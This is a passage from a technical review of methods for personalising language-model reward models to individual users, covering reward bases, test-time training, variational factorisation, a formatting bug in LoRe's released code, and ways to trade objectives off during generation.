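The paper proves that this model can remain wrong about some users even with unlimited labels. The user's true reward direction affects $\bar z$ through a nonlinear function, and one fixed matrix can't undo that function for everyone. This limitation comes from the matrix, since ordinary logistic regression recovers a linear reward from choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided there are enough pairs and they vary in every direction. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient for adapting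 to new users.

The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If $c$ is +1 or −1 depending on the choice and $t$ is the response time, then

$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]} .$$

In simulations with the simplified transformer, accuracy fell from 93.6% on familiar kinds of user to 78.3% on a new kind. Adding response times lowered accuracy on the familiar kinds to 87.8% but raised it on the new kind to 89.1%. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, response times raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy on new people from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples.

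Applying this to chatbot responses would be harder, because people spend much of the time reading, and long answers take longer to read however strong the preference. The formula also uses averages over several people with the same preferences, which a developer with five choices from one person doesn't have.

A large language model may not learn much from labelled examples in its prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models whose input included a user's earlier comparisons, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons. A model that used the labels should have reversed many of its predictions, since the examples now described someone with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

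The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new data was only 53%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics of a user's earlier questions.

Their alternative, test-time training, writes the user's choices into the reward model's weights. For each labelled pair, it takes the internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, $a^+$ and $a^-$, and updates one weight matrix in several of the model's layers:

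$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(a^+ - a^-)^{\top} .$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a vector computed from the reward head. After the update, a new response scores higher if its activations resemble those of the responses the user chose. The updates for all the pairs add up, so information about the user is again stored as a sum of differences between chosen and rejected responses, but now inside the network. Each update has a simple formula and doesn't require backpropagation.

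Swapping every label reverses the sign of the sum, and therefore of the change in the score gap. Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove this for a single transformer block. In full models, swapping the labels changed 78% of the initially correct predictions. A DRM with negative heads reverses all its predictions except ties, because the swap exchanges the losses of $w$ and $-w$ and the model has no underlying shared score. It is therefore fully responsive to the labels, but has no general measure of quality to counteract misleading ones.

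The table shows accuracy for models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on three sets of simulated users.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward for everyone | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient steps from a learned start | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

The third row shows Cai and colleagues' method. Test-time training was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the examples in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to reprocess the examples for each new response.

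None of these comparisons includes a DRM. Unlike a DRM, test-time training needs choices grouped by user, because it fine-tunes the whole reward model to make use of test-time updates.

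## Reward bases learned from many people's choices

A decomposed reward model (DRM) takes its heads from half a million choices and makes no use of who made them. If a dataset does record who chose what, researchers can look for heads in the disagreements between people instead. Person $u$ still gets a weighted sum of $K$ shared heads,

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\big(v_k\cdot\phi(x,y)\big),$$

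but a single fit now produces both the heads $v_k$ and everyone's weights $w_{u,k}$. The set of shared heads is a reward basis.

### Factoring a table of choices

Suppose four people judge the same five pairs of responses. Response 1 is more detailed in the first two pairs and more accurate in the other three. In the table, 1 means a person chose response 1, and −1 means they chose response 2.

| People | Detail, pair 1 | Detail, pair 2 | Accuracy, pair 1 | Accuracy, pair 2 | Accuracy, pair 3 |
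| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two who like detail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two who like terse answers | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone picks the accurate response, and the groups split over detail. These are the only two patterns in the table. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to compute principal components, recovers both from the choices alone. Because the two patterns account for every row, the table has rank two. This approach is called low-rank factorisation.

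Suppose the responses also differ greatly in subject matter, which none of the four people cares about. The first principal component of the embedding differences would probably capture subject matter. The factorisation would leave it out, because it has no effect on who chose what. This is the main advantage of a learned basis, but the method needs several choices from each person, with each choice labelled by who made it.

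The heads also aren't unique. In the example, one basis has a head for accuracy and a head for detail, with weights (1, 1) for the first group and (1, −1) for the second. Another has a head for "accurate and detailed" and a head for "accurate and terse", with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both give exactly the same rewards. In general, if the columns of $V$ are the heads and $R$ is any invertible matrix,

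$$V w_u = (VR)(R^{-1}w_u),$$

so the data can determine the space that the heads span but not the individual heads. A developer who wants definite axes can fit the basis first and then compute principal components of the fitted rewards.

### Learning the basis and questioning new users

PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, initialises its heads and weights with a singular value decomposition of the table of choices, then adjusts them together to maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The fit has many local optima because the heads and weights are multiplied together, and random starting points made the results much more variable. PReF also penalises large weights, since otherwise doubling every head and halving every weight would leave the fit unchanged.

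For a new user, PReF keeps the heads fixed and fits only the weights, by logistic regression with a penalty. It also chooses which pairs to show. Let $q$ be the list of score gaps that the $K$ heads give to a pair, and let $p_s$ be the predicted probability for the user's $s$-th choice so far. The method looks for the pair with the largest

$$q^\top H^{-1} q, \qquad H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,q_s q_s^\top + \beta I ,$$

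where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This quantity is large when the pair tests a combination of heads about which the earlier choices reveal little. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

The researchers also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using heads learned from simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set their weights, then compared GPT-4o's ordinary responses with personalised versions. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is one of the few tests in which real people judged the final responses. However, the researchers didn't include responses personalised for a different volunteer, so some of the improvement could come from qualities that nearly everyone likes.

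PReF needs different people to judge the same responses, which is a practical obstacle. PRISM contains choices by 1,500 people from 75 countries, but they judged responses from their own conversations, so their choices don't form a shared table to factor. The researchers had language models play the participants and add about 50 judgments per prompt. On this augmented data, using more than six heads helped little when each new user supplied 40 choices.

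*LoRe* uses gradient descent to fit heads on a reward model's frozen embeddings, so people who judged different responses can still share heads. Each person's weights on the heads can't be negative, so people with opposite tastes need separate heads, like the "accurate and detailed" and "accurate and terse" heads above. A new user again needs only new weights.

LoRe reports 71.0% accuracy on PRISM with fewer than four examples per person, both for people in the training data and for new people. A single Bradley-Terry head on the same embeddings scored 62.5% overall. Later work gives reason to doubt so large a gain from so little information about each person.

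### More people or more choices per person

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same weighted sum but train the whole language model along with the heads. They also analyse how much data the method needs. Suppose $m$ people each make $n$ choices. For a fixed model with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their bound on the gap between the training loss and the true loss is approximately

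$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{A}{n} + B\right)}$$

when $m$ is large. $A$ is the average variance of the loss within one person's choices, $B$ is the variance of the average loss between people, and $g$ depends only on the desired level of confidence.

Collecting more choices from the same people reduces only the $A$ term. With one choice from each of 10,000 people, the expression under the square root is proportional to $A/10{,}000 + B/10{,}000$. With 100 choices from each of 100 people, it is proportional to $A/10{,}000 + B/100$, so the part due to differences between people is 100 times as large.

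Taken literally, the bound favours one choice per person, but one choice can't determine a person's weights. To apply the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues assume that the model can get extra choices from each person to fit those weights. A dataset for learning a reward basis therefore needs many people and at least a modest number of choices from each.

Barreto and colleagues' main experiments use simulated people who like or dislike each of 13 measurable features, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model on the same ten choices did no better than leaving that layer unchanged. They take this as evidence that features learned without rater identities miss much of the variation between people.

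That would also be a concern for a DRM, whose components come from pooled data. But the refitted layer has far more free weights than a DRM with 50 components, so overfitting may explain part of the layer's failure. The simulated tastes are also unusual, since few people choose an answer based on its adverbs. When Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the "people", their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. For that test, they kept only examples on which at least three of those models disagreed with the majority.

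### Uncertainty about a person's weights

With only a few choices, many different weights can fit a person about equally well. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent a person by a distribution instead of a single point. A neural network turns each labelled pair into a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in each dimension of a "preference space". The method then combines them:

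$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Pairs with a small variance count for more, and the combined variance shrinks as the person makes more choices. Each head also has a distribution in this space, and a person's weight on a head increases as the person's distribution gets closer to the head's. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

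Training also discounts predictions on which the heads disagree. If $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ are the weighted mean and variance of the heads' score gaps for a pair, the predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right).$$

Suppose a person's weight is split evenly between two heads that give gaps of 4 and −2. The mean gap is 1, which alone would give a 73% chance of preferring the first response. Correcting for the variance of 9 lowers the prediction to 62%. The correction never changes which response ranks higher for given weights, but it changes how strongly each pair affects training.

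These formulas measure uncertainty imperfectly. The combined variance $\sigma_u^2$ doesn't depend on how far apart the means $\mu_i$ are, so contradictory choices raise it only if the network has assigned each of them a large variance. The formulas also apply the same discount to someone who reliably wants an even mix of two heads as to someone whose even weights reflect a lack of information.

The predicted probabilities became more accurate in most tests. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.084 with a single Bradley-Terry reward to 0.027. On one version of TL;DR, a dataset of judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, the gap widened slightly. Once the language model has processed the examples, the method sets a new user's weights in under a millisecond, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that fit weights by gradient descent.

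Lee, Kweon and colleagues reran LoRe on all three of the datasets used in its paper. The table shows overall accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | One reward, LoRe paper | LoRe, LoRe paper | One reward, rerun | LoRe, rerun | Variational method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users (simulated) | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| TL;DR, 150 examples per person | 63.7 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
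| PRISM | 62.5 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

LoRe's 8.5-point advantage on PRISM disappears in the rerun. The rerun fine-tunes a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whereas LoRe's own experiments used frozen embeddings from a larger reward model, so it isn't an exact replication. Still, personalisation clearly helps much more with simulated people than with real ones. Even the variational method beats a single reward by only 1.7 points on PRISM, and when the variational method is trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, it scores 58.2%, below the single reward. Scoring each person's choices with someone else's weights would show how much of the 1.7 points comes from personalisation.

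### The formatting error in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues found a more specific problem in LoRe's released preprocessing code, which stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list. When the code inserted the responses into the chat format, only the rejected ones appeared with square brackets and quotation marks. A reward head could therefore rank almost every pair correctly by detecting this punctuation. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so testing on them didn't reveal it.

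Formatting both sides the same way cut LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the original reward model. It also stopped the heads from all converging on the direction that detected the formatting. Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second error. The code was supposed to keep the new heads close to the original reward head, but it had loaded a column from an internal layer of the network in place of that head.

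According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the preprocessing bug had affected the published accuracies. It is unclear exactly how, because the paper reports 71.0% on PRISM rather than 98%, and its single Bradley-Terry head scores only 62.5%, although one head should be enough to detect brackets. The code used for the published table may have differed from the released version. LoRe's developers don't seem to have published a correction or a reply, so the 71.0% figure shouldn't count as evidence that reward bases work on PRISM.

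### Separating shared and personal preferences

A personalised model can beat an existing reward model without learning anything about individuals. It may simply have learned what the people in the new dataset have in common. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, separates the two by writing each person's weights as a shared part plus a personal part:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u .$$

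$V\bar w$ is then a single reward direction for the whole population, and $V\delta_u$ is person $u$'s departure from it. The method fits everything together by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u}\sum_{z\in D_u}\log\sigma\big(z\cdot V(\bar w+\delta_u)\big) + \lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_u \lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2 ,$$

where $D_u$ is the set of embedding differences from person $u$'s choices, $D$ is all of them together, and $N$ is the number of people. Unlike LoRe's weights, these can take either sign. After fitting, the researchers set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measure how much accuracy falls.

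The main experiments used frozen embeddings from the Skywork reward model and covered 200 of Community Alignment's roughly 15,000 participants. Each of the 200 had at least 50 usable pairs, with a median of 225.

With five or more heads, the new method was 3.0 points more accurate than the original reward model, while the corrected version of LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate. LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but only 61% on held-out pairs, compared with 72.5% and 67% for the new method. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to regularisation. They had tuned two penalties for their own method but ran LoRe without its penalty, which matches the objective in the LoRe paper.

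The personal terms did not measurably improve predictions. Removing them changed accuracy on Community Alignment by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six pairs out of 9,010. On PRISM, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than another person's did. The whole 3-point gain on Community Alignment therefore came from the shared direction.

The result didn't change when the analysis included only the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or only the 37 with at least 250. Eldagla and colleagues also varied the penalty on the personal terms from 16 down to zero to check whether it was suppressing them.

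The run with no penalty on the personal terms is less informative than it seems. If $\lambda_\delta$ is zero and $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ isn't, the objective is lowest when the shared term is zero and the personal terms represent all preferences, including those people share. Removing the personal terms should then reduce accuracy to chance. Accuracy barely changed, so training must have stopped well before reaching that minimum, perhaps before the personal terms captured much.

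In a separate experiment, the researchers avoided this ambiguity by fixing the shared direction first. They fitted the basis to 140 people, froze it, and learned only $\delta_u$ for 60 new people.

| Pairs from each new person | Shared direction only | With personal weights | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.6664 | 0.6540 | −0.0124 ± 0.0129 |
| 10 | 0.6664 | 0.6550 | −0.0114 ± 0.0097 |
| 25 | 0.6664 | 0.6630 | −0.0034 ± 0.0036 |
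| 50 | 0.6664 | 0.6611 | −0.0053 ± 0.0034 |

Personal weights never helped, and with few pairs they mostly fitted noise. The original reward model scored 0.6376 on these people, so the shared direction worked about as well for newcomers as for the people it was fitted to. The new weights apply only to the frozen basis, so they can't recover any directions on which people disagree that the first fit missed.

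### Planted preferences

A null result could mean that people don't differ much or that the method can't detect how they differ. To test the method, Eldagla and colleagues used their 60 synthetic users, whose tastes they had set. All the users judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. If each user had judged only responses written for them, a single head could have predicted the choices by recognising tailored responses. The researchers also kept whole prompts out of training so the model couldn't memorise the winning responses.

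On one split, a single direction shared by everyone was 52% accurate, while each person's own direction was 91% accurate. Averaged over four splits, a person's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's. The method matched only about half of the people to their own planted direction, though it still did better than LoRe.

The second control used real embeddings from PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues removed any existing preference along a chosen direction, then added an artificial one, with half the people favouring one end and half the other. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. The method can therefore find a strong preference even with as few choices per person as PRISM has.

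The planted preference was very strong, however. The weakest one reported added a shift half as long as a typical embedding difference. If differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, their typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, so the shift was about 32 times that size. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly, so the actual ratio may differ. Testing a series of much weaker planted preferences would show how small a personal difference the method can detect.

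Reasonable Preference Reversal is a benchmark built around opposing criteria, so the DRM's results on it are more comparable to these controls than to the tests on real people. A DRM could do very well on this benchmark and still gain little from the differences between PRISM participants, which are weaker and noisier. None of these studies tests a DRM on individual people in PRISM or Community Alignment.

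### How stable is the shared direction?

The shared direction is easier to reproduce as a ranking than as a vector. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two groups and fitted a direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, but their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92. The vectors differ mainly in directions along which real responses hardly vary, which has little effect on the scores.

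A small cosine between a principal component and a trained head doesn't show that they reward different things. The shared direction for Community Alignment had a cosine of 0.05 with the original reward head, yet their scores had a correlation of 0.75. Researchers should therefore compare the scores on real pairs as well as the angle.

The shared direction also depends on the dataset it was fitted to. On Community Alignment, the direction fitted to PRISM was 59.8% accurate, compared with 63.6% for the original reward head and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. The two datasets differ in their participants and in how the responses were written, and this test doesn't separate the effects of those differences.

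### Personal weights on sparse features

Movva and colleagues did find a benefit from personalisation on Community Alignment, using features from their sparse autoencoder. They first measured how much each feature's effect varies between annotators. In their model, person $u$'s coefficient on feature $j$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. A large $\tau_j$ means people disagree about the feature.

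Writing in paragraphs instead of lists was the most divisive feature, with a $\tau$ of 0.42 compared with 0.22 for the next. Its mean coefficient was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. The effect of paragraphs also varied with age, education and gender, while the effect of mentioning sustainability varied with politics and country.

Movva and colleagues then personalised only the weight on paragraphs. They fitted a general model to annotators who had made relatively few choices, and used it as the starting point for each of the more active annotators. Learning the weight from 16 of a person's conversations raised AUC on that person's other conversations by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant improvement. When they had only a few conversations to learn from, choosing the ones where the responses differed most on this feature gave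 larger gains than choosing at random.

| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | 8B reward model | General text embeddings |
| Personal part | Weights on 1 to 20 learned heads | One weight, on paragraphs versus lists |
| Data per person | Median of 225 pairs before splitting | Up to 16 conversations |
| Held-out data | Conversation turns | Whole conversations |
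| Comparison model | Shared direction from the same people | General model from less active annotators |
| Effect | −0.07 ± 0.19 points of accuracy | Up to +1.1% AUC |

The different measures don't explain the disagreement. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the AUC gain corresponds to somewhat less than one percentage point of pairwise accuracy, which is still several times the spread in Eldagla and colleagues' estimate.

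A more likely explanation is that Movva and colleagues gave their model much more information about where people differ. It had to estimate only one number for each person, on the feature with the most disagreement, and $\tau$ indicated how much that number was likely to vary. Reward Basis Decomposition has to learn the directions of disagreement, and it penalizes departures equally in every direction, so it could easily miss a modest disagreement about lists.

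The comparison models also differ. Active annotators, as a group, may have different tastes from people who make only a few choices. A personal weight would correct for that difference even if the active annotators all agreed with one another. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiment, the shared direction would capture it. The large $\tau$ for paragraphs shows that individual annotators differ, but not how much of the AUC gain comes from those differences. Movva and colleagues also seem to have picked the feature using data from some of the same annotators they tested it on. This probably matters little, because paragraphs led the next feature by a wide margin.

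Eldagla and colleagues limit their null result to what their method can recover with one reward model's embeddings, linear rewards and the available data. They say it doesn't show that individual preferences are absent. The method could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the embeddings encode differently. A useful next experiment would give their model a single personal weight on a fixed direction for paragraphs versus lists, and keep the shared direction fitted to the same people. It would then score each person with their own weight and with someone else's.

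## Trading objectives off when a response is produced

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a user's weighted heads rank existing responses, but the user wants a new response. A developer can use the heads to choose among several responses from a language model, to influence each word as the model writes, or to train the model.

### Choosing among several responses

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer samples $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest weighted sum of scores. The developer can then change the weights and choose again from the same responses. The main drawback is having to generate $n$ responses instead of one.

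Best-of-n can only return responses that the language model wrote. If one response in 100 is funny, a batch of 16 has only a 15% chance of containing a funny one, and no weight on humour can make best-of-n return a funny response from the other 85% of batches.

Luo and colleagues' main experiments and appendix ablations all measure how accurately decomposed reward models (DRMs) rank existing pairs of responses, so it is unknown whether users would like the responses that a DRM scores highest. A DRM can rank ordinary pairs accurately and still choose poorly from a large batch, because picking the top score favours responses that the model overrates.

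The closest evidence comes from hypothesis reweighting (HyRe), the weighting rule that the DRM borrows. Lee and colleagues used their own trained heads to choose among model-written summaries that people had already rated. The win rate was 61.4% with equal weights on the heads, 60.0% with weights from one labelled example, and 63.5% with weights from 16 examples, compared with 50% for a random choice. Most of the gain over chance therefore came from the equally weighted heads, and reweighting with 16 examples added about two points.

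### What a weighted sum can't choose

Suppose one head scores humour, another scores rigour, and the language model has written three responses. The table shows the weighted sum of each response's two scores for different weights on humour, with the rest of the weight on rigour.

| Response | (Humour, rigour) | Weight 0.8 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.2 | Lower of the two scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
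| A | (10, 0) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With weight $k$ on humour, A scores $10k$ and B scores $10(1-k)$. One of these is always at least 5, so C never scores highest. Yet C is on the Pareto front, since A is less rigorous and B is less funny. A user who wants an answer that is both fairly funny and fairly rigorous can't get C by adjusting the weights. If C scored (6, 6), it would score highest for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

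The problem is less serious for a policy's average scores over many responses. A language model that writes A half the time and B half the time averages (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. If policies can mix responses freely, weighted sums can reach every part of the front of average scores, but each user still gets either a joke without substance or a rigorous answer without jokes.

Another form of scalarisation, the max-min rule, picks the response whose lowest score is highest, which here is C. However, it would also prefer (4, 4) to (3.9, 10). It also depends on where each scale starts, and neither Bradley-Terry heads nor principal components have a meaningful zero point. Adding 10 to every rigour score changes the lowest scores to 10 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, so A wins. The same shift doesn't affect the ranking under a weighted sum, because adding a constant to one head changes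 every candidate's total by the same amount.

The max-min rule would also give strange results with a DRM's full list of heads. The list contains both $w$ and $-w$, so the lower of their two scores is the negative of the component score's absolute value. The rule would therefore pick the response whose largest absolute component score is smallest. A developer would have to choose one sign for each component before using the rule.

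### Scale and correlation

Equal weights don't give heads equal influence unless their scores have similar spreads. Every DRM head has length one, but the standard deviation of its score gaps is the square root of its eigenvalue. If a user gives equal weights to two components with eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the first accounts for 99% of the variance of their sum on the pairs used to compute them.

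*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the batch of candidates, so that rescaling a reward doesn't change the effect of the user's weights. But normalising can magnify trivial differences. If all the candidates are about equally funny, tiny differences in their humour scores count as much as large differences in rigour.

The developer should also scale the component scores the same way when estimating the weights and when selecting responses. Suppose HyRe fits a user's choices with the reward $2A - B$, where A and B are raw component scores with standard deviations of 10 and 1. If the developer divides each score by its standard deviation before selecting responses but keeps the same weights, the reward becomes $0.2A - B$, which represents different tastes.

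Even with equal spreads, changing the weight on one head can affect another. The covariance between the scores from heads $i$ and $j$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_i\cdot\phi,\; w_j\cdot\phi) = w_i^\top \operatorname{Cov}(\phi)\, w_j ,$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}(\phi)$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings of the responses being scored. Principal components give uncorrelated score gaps on the pairs used to compute them. New responses have a different covariance matrix, especially if another language model wrote them, and orthogonal heads can then give correlated scores. For example, suppose the heads are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and

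$$\operatorname{Cov}(\phi) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The heads are orthogonal, but their scores have a correlation of 0.75. If the scores are roughly normal, choosing a response that scores one point higher on the first head also raises the score on the second by 0.75 points on average. A developer can check for such a correlation by scoring a few hundred of the language model's own responses.

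### Helpful or harmless

Lee and colleagues measured how far reweighting can move a reward model between two conflicting goals. They used pairs from HH-RLHF, in which annotators chose either the more helpful or the less harmful response. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on helpful pairs | 73.0 | 32.6 |
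| Fine-tuned on harmless pairs | 32.1 | 73.3 |
| Original reward model | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| 100 heads, reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| 100 heads, reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2 | 57.7 |

Fine-tuning on either helpfulness or harmlessness lowers accuracy on the other to about 32%, well below chance, so the two sets of choices often conflict. Reweighting does much less damage. Compared with equal weights, adapting to harmlessness raises accuracy by 6.8 points on harmless pairs and lowers it by 2.1 on helpful ones. Only adapting to helpfulness retains or slightly improves accuracy on the other goal, although Lee and colleagues say this of adaptation without that restriction.

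Reweighting is gentle partly because these heads can't change responses very much. It achieves only about 30% of fine-tuning's gain in harmlessness. That may suit a provider who wants to limit how much users can change the model, but not a user whose tastes are far from average.

### Merging trained policies

Best-of-n generates and scores every candidate each time a user asks a question. Training the language model moves most of that computation to an earlier stage. The most direct approach is to train a separate policy (a language model that a developer is training or guiding with rewards) on each weighted sum of the objectives. This quickly takes a lot of computation, because there are many more possible weightings than objectives.

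Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describe several cheaper methods. Rewarded Soups, from 2023, trains one policy per objective and then averages their parameters:

$$\theta(k) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} k_m\,\theta^{(m)} .$$

A user who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% humour gets a model whose parameters are a weighted average of two policies' parameters, with 70% of the weight on the helpfulness policy and 30% on the humour policy. This works only if the policies share an architecture and a starting point, and training does not ensure that the average will behave as intended. Bone Soups trains each policy on a mixture of objectives that favours one of them, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, then calculates how to merge the policies. Multi-objective decoding keeps the policies separate and mixes their predictions for each token, so every policy must run throughout.

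### Guiding each token

A developer can also leave the main language model unchanged and use a small reward model to guide it as it writes. An ordinary reward model isn't suited to this because it learns to score finished responses, and its scores for half-written ones can be inaccurate. An autoregressive reward model instead assigns a probability $\pi_r$ to each possible next token. Multiplying this by the base model's probability gives

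$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward model more influence. Suppose the base model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta=1$, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the second word's probability rises to 73%.

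An earlier method, GenARM, trains one such reward model for each objective and adds up their weighted log-probabilities. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a single reward model that takes the user's weights as an input. A small matrix that depends on the weights adjusts the model's parameters. The researchers train it by repeatedly drawing random weights and minimising the sum of the objectives' losses under those weights, so the model learns the trade-offs directly.

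In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B as the base model, PARM's front had a hypervolume of 113.4, compared with 99.3 for GenARM, 90.0 for multi-objective decoding and 69.8 for Rewarded Soups. Hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that a front matches or beats. The 7B reward model could also guide a 65B base model, where PARM's hypervolume was 121.7 and GenARM's was 114.8. With three objectives and smaller models, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48.

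Existing reward models supplied all the scores in these tests, so the results show that PARM produces responses those models score highly, but not that people prefer its responses. PARM's training data must also label which response in each pair is better on each objective. *MATO* (2026) objects that token-level guidance requires a trained reward model for each preference, which is hard to keep up as users' preferences change and new objectives appear.

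### Stating the weights in the prompt

Lee, Cho and Park train a single policy to follow weights written in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, draws a set of weights for each training prompt, adds them to the prompt, and uses reinforcement learning to maximise the matching weighted sum of rewards. Users can then change the trade-off by changing the weights in the prompt.

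The difficulty is deciding which weights to practise on. When the researchers drew mostly balanced weights, the policy learned the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness well but covered little of the trade-off between humour and helpfulness. Drawing mostly extreme weights worked better for that pair. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{k\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[k\cdot r\big].$$

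Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $r$ is the reward vector, and $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that sum to one. The policy is trained to raise the expected reward, while an adversary changes $\alpha$ to favour the weights under which the policy's expected reward is lowest.

With raw rewards, the adversary would focus on whichever objective had the largest numbers. The researchers replace them, for the adversary only, with a smoothed version of each response's rank in the batch. The smoothed ranks always average one half, so a weighting looks bad only if the policy's responses rank low on the objectives prioritised in the prompt. The adversary therefore searches for weights that the policy tends to ignore.

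In the main comparison, which used LLaMA-2-7B throughout, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups and 101.94 for eleven separate policies. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when the researchers rescored the responses with reward models not used in training. This makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of its own reward models, though people didn't judge the responses in this test either.

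### Keeping a few policies

Some providers would rather test a handful of fixed models than let users choose from infinitely many weightings. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every weighting. If $J_k(\pi)$ is policy $\pi$'s average weighted reward, less any penalty for straying from the original model, and $\text{opt}_k$ is the best achievable value, the set must contain a policy with

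$$J_k(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{opt}_k - \delta$$

for every $k$. The developer chooses tolerances that determine $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and looser tolerances allow a smaller set.

The PALM algorithm lays a grid over the possible weightings but avoids training a policy for each point, partly because the best achievable value is a convex function of the weights. Suppose that value is 10 when all the weight is on helpfulness and 8 when it is all on brevity. By convexity, no policy can then exceed 9 with equal weights. If an existing policy already achieves 8.8 with equal weights, training another could gain at most 0.2, so PALM can skip that weighting. Finally, it discards policies that the others make redundant.

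In the largest test, Kim and colleagues used four of ArmoRM's 19 heads, chosen because they overlapped little. The grid had 14,911 weightings, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five. When the researchers tested those five on random weightings of all 19 heads, performance fell only moderately, probably because many of ArmoRM's heads give similar scores.

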